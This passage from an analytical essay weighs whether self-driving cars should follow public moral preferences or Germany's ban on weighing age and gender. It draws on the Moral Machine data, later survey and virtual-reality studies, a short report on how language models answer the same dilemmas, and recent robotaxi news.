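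Negligence law also makes it hard for manufacturers to rely on public preferences. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and in *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency* the UK Supreme Court held that this is a legal standard for the court to apply, so a party cannot prove it by calling ordinary people to say how they would have acted. If a car killed an old man because of an age rule, the manufacturer could hardly defend itself with a survey, however large. Parliament could still authorise the rule by statute, so this objection applies more to companies than to lawmakers.

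### Why ethicists cannot simply decide

Savulescu and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They point out that most people once held views about women and race that are now recognised as prejudice, and that nobody should program cars to favour one ethnic group even if the public wanted it. But they give three reasons not to ignore the public altogether.

Ethical theories conflict. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, utilitarians would divert it and some of their opponents would not. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. Policymakers who defer to theory still have to choose a theory, and they may choose the one that suits their existing opinions.

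Engineers who want to test driving systems also lack universally accepted moral principles. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore collects widely shared ones from several sources, including the German commission's guidelines. The first is equal treatment of individuals. People may agree on a general principle like this more easily than on how it applies to a particular crash.

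The second reason is that philosophers rely on intuitions too, and research suggests that the wording of a case can sway philosophers as it does other people. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". This argument works well against anyone who dismisses intuitions as such, but less well against Vöneky, who relies on treaties and not on her own intuitions.

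Their last reason is that, in a democracy, agreement with public preferences counts in a policy's favour, even though a law can be legitimate without popular support if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. In Germany, democratic considerations also partly support the ban, because an elected parliament adopted it. The Moral Machine's players, a self-selected group from around the world, have a weaker claim to speak for German voters than that parliament does.

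### Screening and testing preferences

One proposal, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), adapts a method from the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's version, a person adjusts both their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. CREP starts from the public's judgments instead. It also doesn't revise moral theories, because it aims to find a defensible policy, not to settle which theory is true.

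Researchers first exclude answers that depend on wording, order or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and give people time to reflect. Where possible, they also compare people's answers with their behavior. In surveys, for example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

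The next step is to compare the surviving preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference that all or most reasonable theories reject is discarded, however popular it is, and one that several support gains weight. Citizens' juries and similar groups deliberate where feasible, and policymakers make the recommendation with expert advice. CREP has no formula for preferences that some theories support and others reject, though policymakers can give more weight to the theories that better reflect public views.

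Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine's data pass the screening. Players who saw only the pictures chose much like those who read the descriptions, and no demographic trait reversed a preference. Their assessment is rather lenient, because the game did not require anyone to reflect, a large sample can still be unrepresentative, and players could not choose to treat the characters equally.

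They then apply simplified versions of three theories, in which Kantians refuse to trade one person's rights for the good of others, utilitarians maximise well-being, and contractualists choose the rule people would want if they did not know who they would be in the crash.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Verdict under CREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
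| Women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Discard |
| Young over old | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the gap is large | Large gaps may count, but more deliberation is needed |

On whether the number of lives should matter, they cite a study of intensive care in which 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two tossed a coin. They call the Kantian approach "wildly inconsistent" with public preferences, but they mean a strict version that would toss a coin. Rule 9 is less strict, so it is closer to CREP on this question than the table suggests.

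They are further apart on age. Utilitarians favour the young because they have more life ahead, and contractualists may do so for reasons similar to the lifetime argument. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a large age difference should perhaps count but a small one should not, so a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

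The distinction comes from the intensive-care study, where participants chose between two infants with different life expectancies. They favoured the infant who would live much longer, but mostly preferred a coin toss when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. The study is weak evidence about crashes because both patients were infants, so it shows how people value years to come but not whether they would give an old person less protection.

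The two theories that support an age rule may also amount to something closer to one argument than two. Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people who do not know who they will be often choose as utilitarians would. And because CREP accepts declarations and guidelines as inputs, German policymakers could give the constitutional principle of dignity much more weight and reject an age rule.

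The same reasoning extends to disability, which Rule 9 covers as physical or mental constitution. Participants in the intensive-care study always put the non-disabled infant first, even when the other infant's disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues reject that preference when the disability is mild but consider profound cognitive impairment "arguably" relevant. Supporters of a fixed rule can fairly ask who would draw that boundary and how a car would apply it.

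### The European expert group

Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote the Moral Machine paper, chaired a fourteen-member European Commission expert group that took a different approach to dilemma situations in 2020. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020) includes the ban on using age and gender among the important principles set by earlier groups, and it does not propose that cars follow survey results.

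A car shifts risk between road users whenever it chooses a speed or leaves a cyclist more room, and Bonnefon and colleagues treat a dilemma as the extreme case of this. If the car has distributed risk fairly throughout the events that led to a crash, and no reasonable measure could have prevented the dilemma, they regard what it then does as acceptable by default.

One proposed test of fairness compares a group's share of traffic harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours people spend in traffic but 15% of the deaths, for example, their share of the harm would be three times their share of time on the road. Regulators could then require cars to lower this ratio, as long as the total harm to other groups did not rise.

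Cars could also slow down and leave more space around young children, whose movements are harder to predict. This partly addresses the worry about a backlash, because it would make children safer without requiring any car to hit an older person instead.

When a car has no safe path left, the priorities its engineers gave it still help determine where it goes. If the car is programmed to take extra care around children and that caution still applies at that moment, it may work as an age rule. If the caution no longer applies, engineers have to specify when it ends. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that it may be hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma.

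The recommendations give the public a role in debating the principles. Governments, researchers and manufacturers should explain the approach, discuss its implications with the public, and debate any decision to give some people more protection than others. The group's own consultation was narrower, with one of its six formal meetings held as a workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts commented on a draft.

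## What people choose when equal treatment is an option

Most people chose equal treatment when two psychologists offered it as an option in a survey. People debating public preferences have so far assumed that the public disagrees with Rule 9, but the main evidence for this comes from the Moral Machine, where players could not choose equal treatment.

### Three surveys with a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray challenged the Moral Machine paper. Both papers appeared in Nature. Bigman and Gray argued that making survey respondents choose between victims is a bad way to detect a wish for equal treatment, and they cited Rule 9 as one expression of that wish.

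Their main study had 1,174 participants in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered eight general questions about how self-driving cars should behave, rather than judging drawings of crashes. There was one question for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. About half the participants, picked at random, had to choose between two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

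The forced-choice group answered much as Moral Machine participants had. On gender, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, according to Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers. On that question, about 40% still preferred it to saving the larger group, according to Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues' *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022).

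The two sets of answers are compatible. Someone who thinks gender should not matter may still lean slightly towards saving a woman, and a forced choice records that slight lean as a choice to save her. Bigman and Gray use race as an example. If a game made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might well reveal a bias, but nobody should conclude that people want cars to take race into account.

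"Treat equally" is vague about what the car should do, so in a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray replaced it with an answer saying that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. This wording is very close to the first sentence of Rule 9. For gender, 92.6% of participants chose this answer, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. The only large change from the main study was on lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law, a preference that does not clearly conflict with the German rules.

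Finally, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One decided using only structural features, including the number of people at risk, and the other also used personal features. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. Of the three studies, this one most resembles a decision a regulator might face, but it provides little evidence about age. The losing car considered age, gender and status together, so a participant who wanted to protect children but objected to ranking people by status had no suitable car to vote for.

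### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad and colleagues accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can change the results, and that their players could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. But they argued that players could have done so indirectly by ignoring age in their choices. If millions of players had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared.

A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a share *e* of players ignore age, and so spare the younger side half the time, while everyone else always spares it. The AMCE for age is then:

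*e* × 0 + (1 − *e*) × 1 = 1 − *e*

Since the actual effect was 0.49, the share of players who ignored age, *e*, could have been as high as 51%. It could not have been 80%, because the effect would then have been at most 0.20. Either the players were very different from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who would choose equal treatment spare the young when that option is missing. The second explanation is more likely, since Bigman and Gray's participants favoured the young when they had to choose. We therefore can't tell from the AMCE how many people want cars to ignore age.

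The reply makes a stronger case about wording. In the main study, the first two answers used the word "kill" but the third, equal treatment, did not, which made it sound harmless. Awad and colleagues suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate. They also point out that when the second study changed the wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

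Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the participants changed too. The second study used a convenience sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, instead of samples resembling the national populations. The drop also would not have reversed the result on age. If age was among the affected questions and support for equal treatment fell by the full 27 points, about 53% would still have wanted it, though a harsher wording might have removed that narrow majority.

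### The sliders

Awad and colleagues also released data left out of their original paper. After the 13 dilemmas, players who volunteered to help explain their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players could set it to the middle to value both equally. No text described the middle position, so loaded wording could not affect the answers. The data cover 585,531 players who moved at least one slider.

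Players most often set the sliders to the middle, for equal treatment, on gender, fitness and social status, but not on age, where the final positions clearly leaned towards the young. Social status was the only factor on which the slider results contradicted those of the game. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that players would be unhappy to see a car act on.

These results would be more convincing if every slider had started in the middle. Instead, the software set each one to an estimate of the player's preference, based on the answers just given. Someone who had spared the young would find the age slider already set toward the young and would have to move it to ask for equality. The estimates were also rough, since a session has only two dilemmas designed to test age.

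More than 99% of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, but they may not have reconsidered every one. Awad and colleagues therefore also analysed each slider using only the players who had moved it, and found much the same pattern. The number of these players ranged from 581,496 for the most-moved slider to 190,862 for the least-moved, which about two thirds of players left alone.

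This second analysis is better evidence, but the slider's starting position could still have influenced people who moved it. A player who shifted it from strongly favouring the young to slightly favouring them still counts as preferring the young. The analysis also leaves out everyone who didn't move the slider because it already started where they wanted it, whether in the middle or at one end.

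The starting positions cannot fully explain the results, because they did not prevent players from choosing equality on status. But in the dilemmas, the preference for the young was stronger than the preference for high status, so the age sliders probably started further from the middle on average. The data are good evidence that many players still favoured the young when they could choose equality, but poor evidence of how many did, or how strongly.

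### Gender, status and age

The table brings together the results for the four personal features on which Rule 9 and the Moral Machine seemed to conflict.

| Personal feature | Forced choice in the Moral Machine | Support for equal treatment in Bigman and Gray | Sliders in Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women (weaker preference) | 97.9%, then 92.6% after rewording | Equality most common |
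| Fitness | The fit (weaker preference) | 88.8% after rewording | Equality most common |
| Social status | Higher status (weaker preference) | 84.7% after rewording | Equality most common |
| Age | The young (among the three strongest) | About 80% before rewording | Leaned towards the young |

People mostly wanted cars to treat men and women equally under both methods, so the public seems to agree with Rule 9 on gender. It also seems to agree on status, since the Moral Machine team's own data undermine the game's result. These conclusions are best supported for the United States and Britain, the only countries that Bigman and Gray surveyed.

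The question of age remains unsettled, because most of Bigman and Gray's participants sided with Rule 9, while slider responses favoured the young. This may be partly because the survey offered only three answers, two of which always sacrificed one age group. Someone who thinks a child's life should count for a little more might reject both and choose equality, but move a slider slightly towards the baby. That person could support Rule 9 as a policy and still appear in the slider data as preferring the young.

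### Behind the wheel

People might also choose differently in a car than on a questionnaire. Researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany tested this with virtual-reality headsets. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) and *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) report on the same 189 participants, whose average age was 24. Each participant drove a simulated car at 36 km/h through fog until obstacles appeared in both lanes, then had four seconds to choose a lane. The screen went black just before the collision.

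About 90% spared a child over an adult or an elderly man, and 72% spared the adult over the elderly man. To check whether the child's height explained this, the researchers added a kneeling man as tall as the child. The child still survived in 79% of those cases, so height was not the main reason.

But 62% also spared the kneeling man over a standing one, perhaps because they thought a crash would injure him more badly. Faulhaber and colleagues accept that a similar concern may have made participants more likely to spare the child. The apparent preference for youth may therefore partly be a preference for sparing whoever is more likely to die. Several participants said that the car was too slow to kill anyone.

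The drivers also departed from Rule 9 of the German rules, which forbids sacrificing uninvolved people, such as pedestrians on the pavement. In about 90% of the relevant trials, they drove onto the pavement and hit one person there to save a group in the road. Most also hit an adult on the pavement to save a child in the road. Bergmann and colleagues see a mismatch between the commission's norms and people's intuitions about both age and people on the pavement, though they call the norm protecting people on the pavement well justified.

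In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) directly compared virtual reality with text. In one experiment, 85 participants made choices either in a headset, with about four seconds per choice, or at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as realistic scenes and others as text. In another experiment, 93 participants wore headsets and had either about four seconds or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds per choice.

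Overall, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10% of the time. They chose much the same way with four seconds to decide as with unlimited time, although the samples were too small to rule out some difference on age. Only the shortest time limits clearly weakened the age preference. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether hurried participants misidentified the figures and pressed the wrong button or lacked the time to weigh one life against another.

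Realism and moderate time pressure therefore do not seem to explain why the Moral Machine and Bigman and Gray's survey disagree. The drivers also faced a forced choice between two lanes with a person in each, which left them no obvious way to treat both people equally. These experiments are good evidence that young Germans, mostly students, would spare a child if they were driving, but they do not show that the same people would want the law to make every car do so.

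### Ordinary traffic

Presentation made a bigger difference in Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues' *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), which covers everyday incidents involving human drivers. In one story, a parent taking a child to school approaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The researchers varied whether the driver was a good or bad person, obeyed the rules, and had a minor collision. They presented the stories as text or video to 457 professional ethicists, who rated the acceptability of the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. They also showed similar scenes to 146 students on a 360-degree screen.

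Both the ethicists and the students responded more to the driver's character than to rules or outcomes. Ethicists rated good drivers 2.39 points higher than bad ones on average, but their other judgments depended on whether they read the stories or watched them. Readers rated drivers 1.97 points higher when there was no collision, while viewers hardly distinguished between the outcomes. Viewers preferred drivers who obeyed the rules, but readers, oddly, preferred those who broke them.

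Cecchini and colleagues did not vary the age of anyone at risk, so their results neither support nor undermine Rule 9. The results suggest that people's judgments of a real crash could depend on how they learn about it and what they think of the driver. It is less clear how this would apply to a driverless car. The bad characters in the stories, such as an abusive parent, were also rather extreme.

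### Language models

Many language models would breach Rule 9 if they steered a car the way they answer these dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gave forced choices to 52 models from 2023 and 2024, and many of them favoured women more strongly than human players had. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o spared the young in about 60% of choices (an AMCE of about 0.2), a weaker preference than the players showed. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models a third option, escalating a Moral Machine dilemma instead of deciding it, and they took it in 68% to 100% of cases.

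### Reactions to real crashes

Robotaxis now operate in several American cities, so public reactions to real accidents could provide some evidence on the backlash that Awad and colleagues predicted. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether those reactions depended on who was hit.

The news reports found in the search are about other problems. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo. The problems it describes include cars disrupting emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

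Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk* that a San Francisco father said a Waymo car had stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell on a crossing. Waymo said that the car would not have hit her. Nothing in the report suggests that the car had to choose between the girl and anyone else. One incident also cannot show whether people would have cared less if an older pedestrian had fallen.
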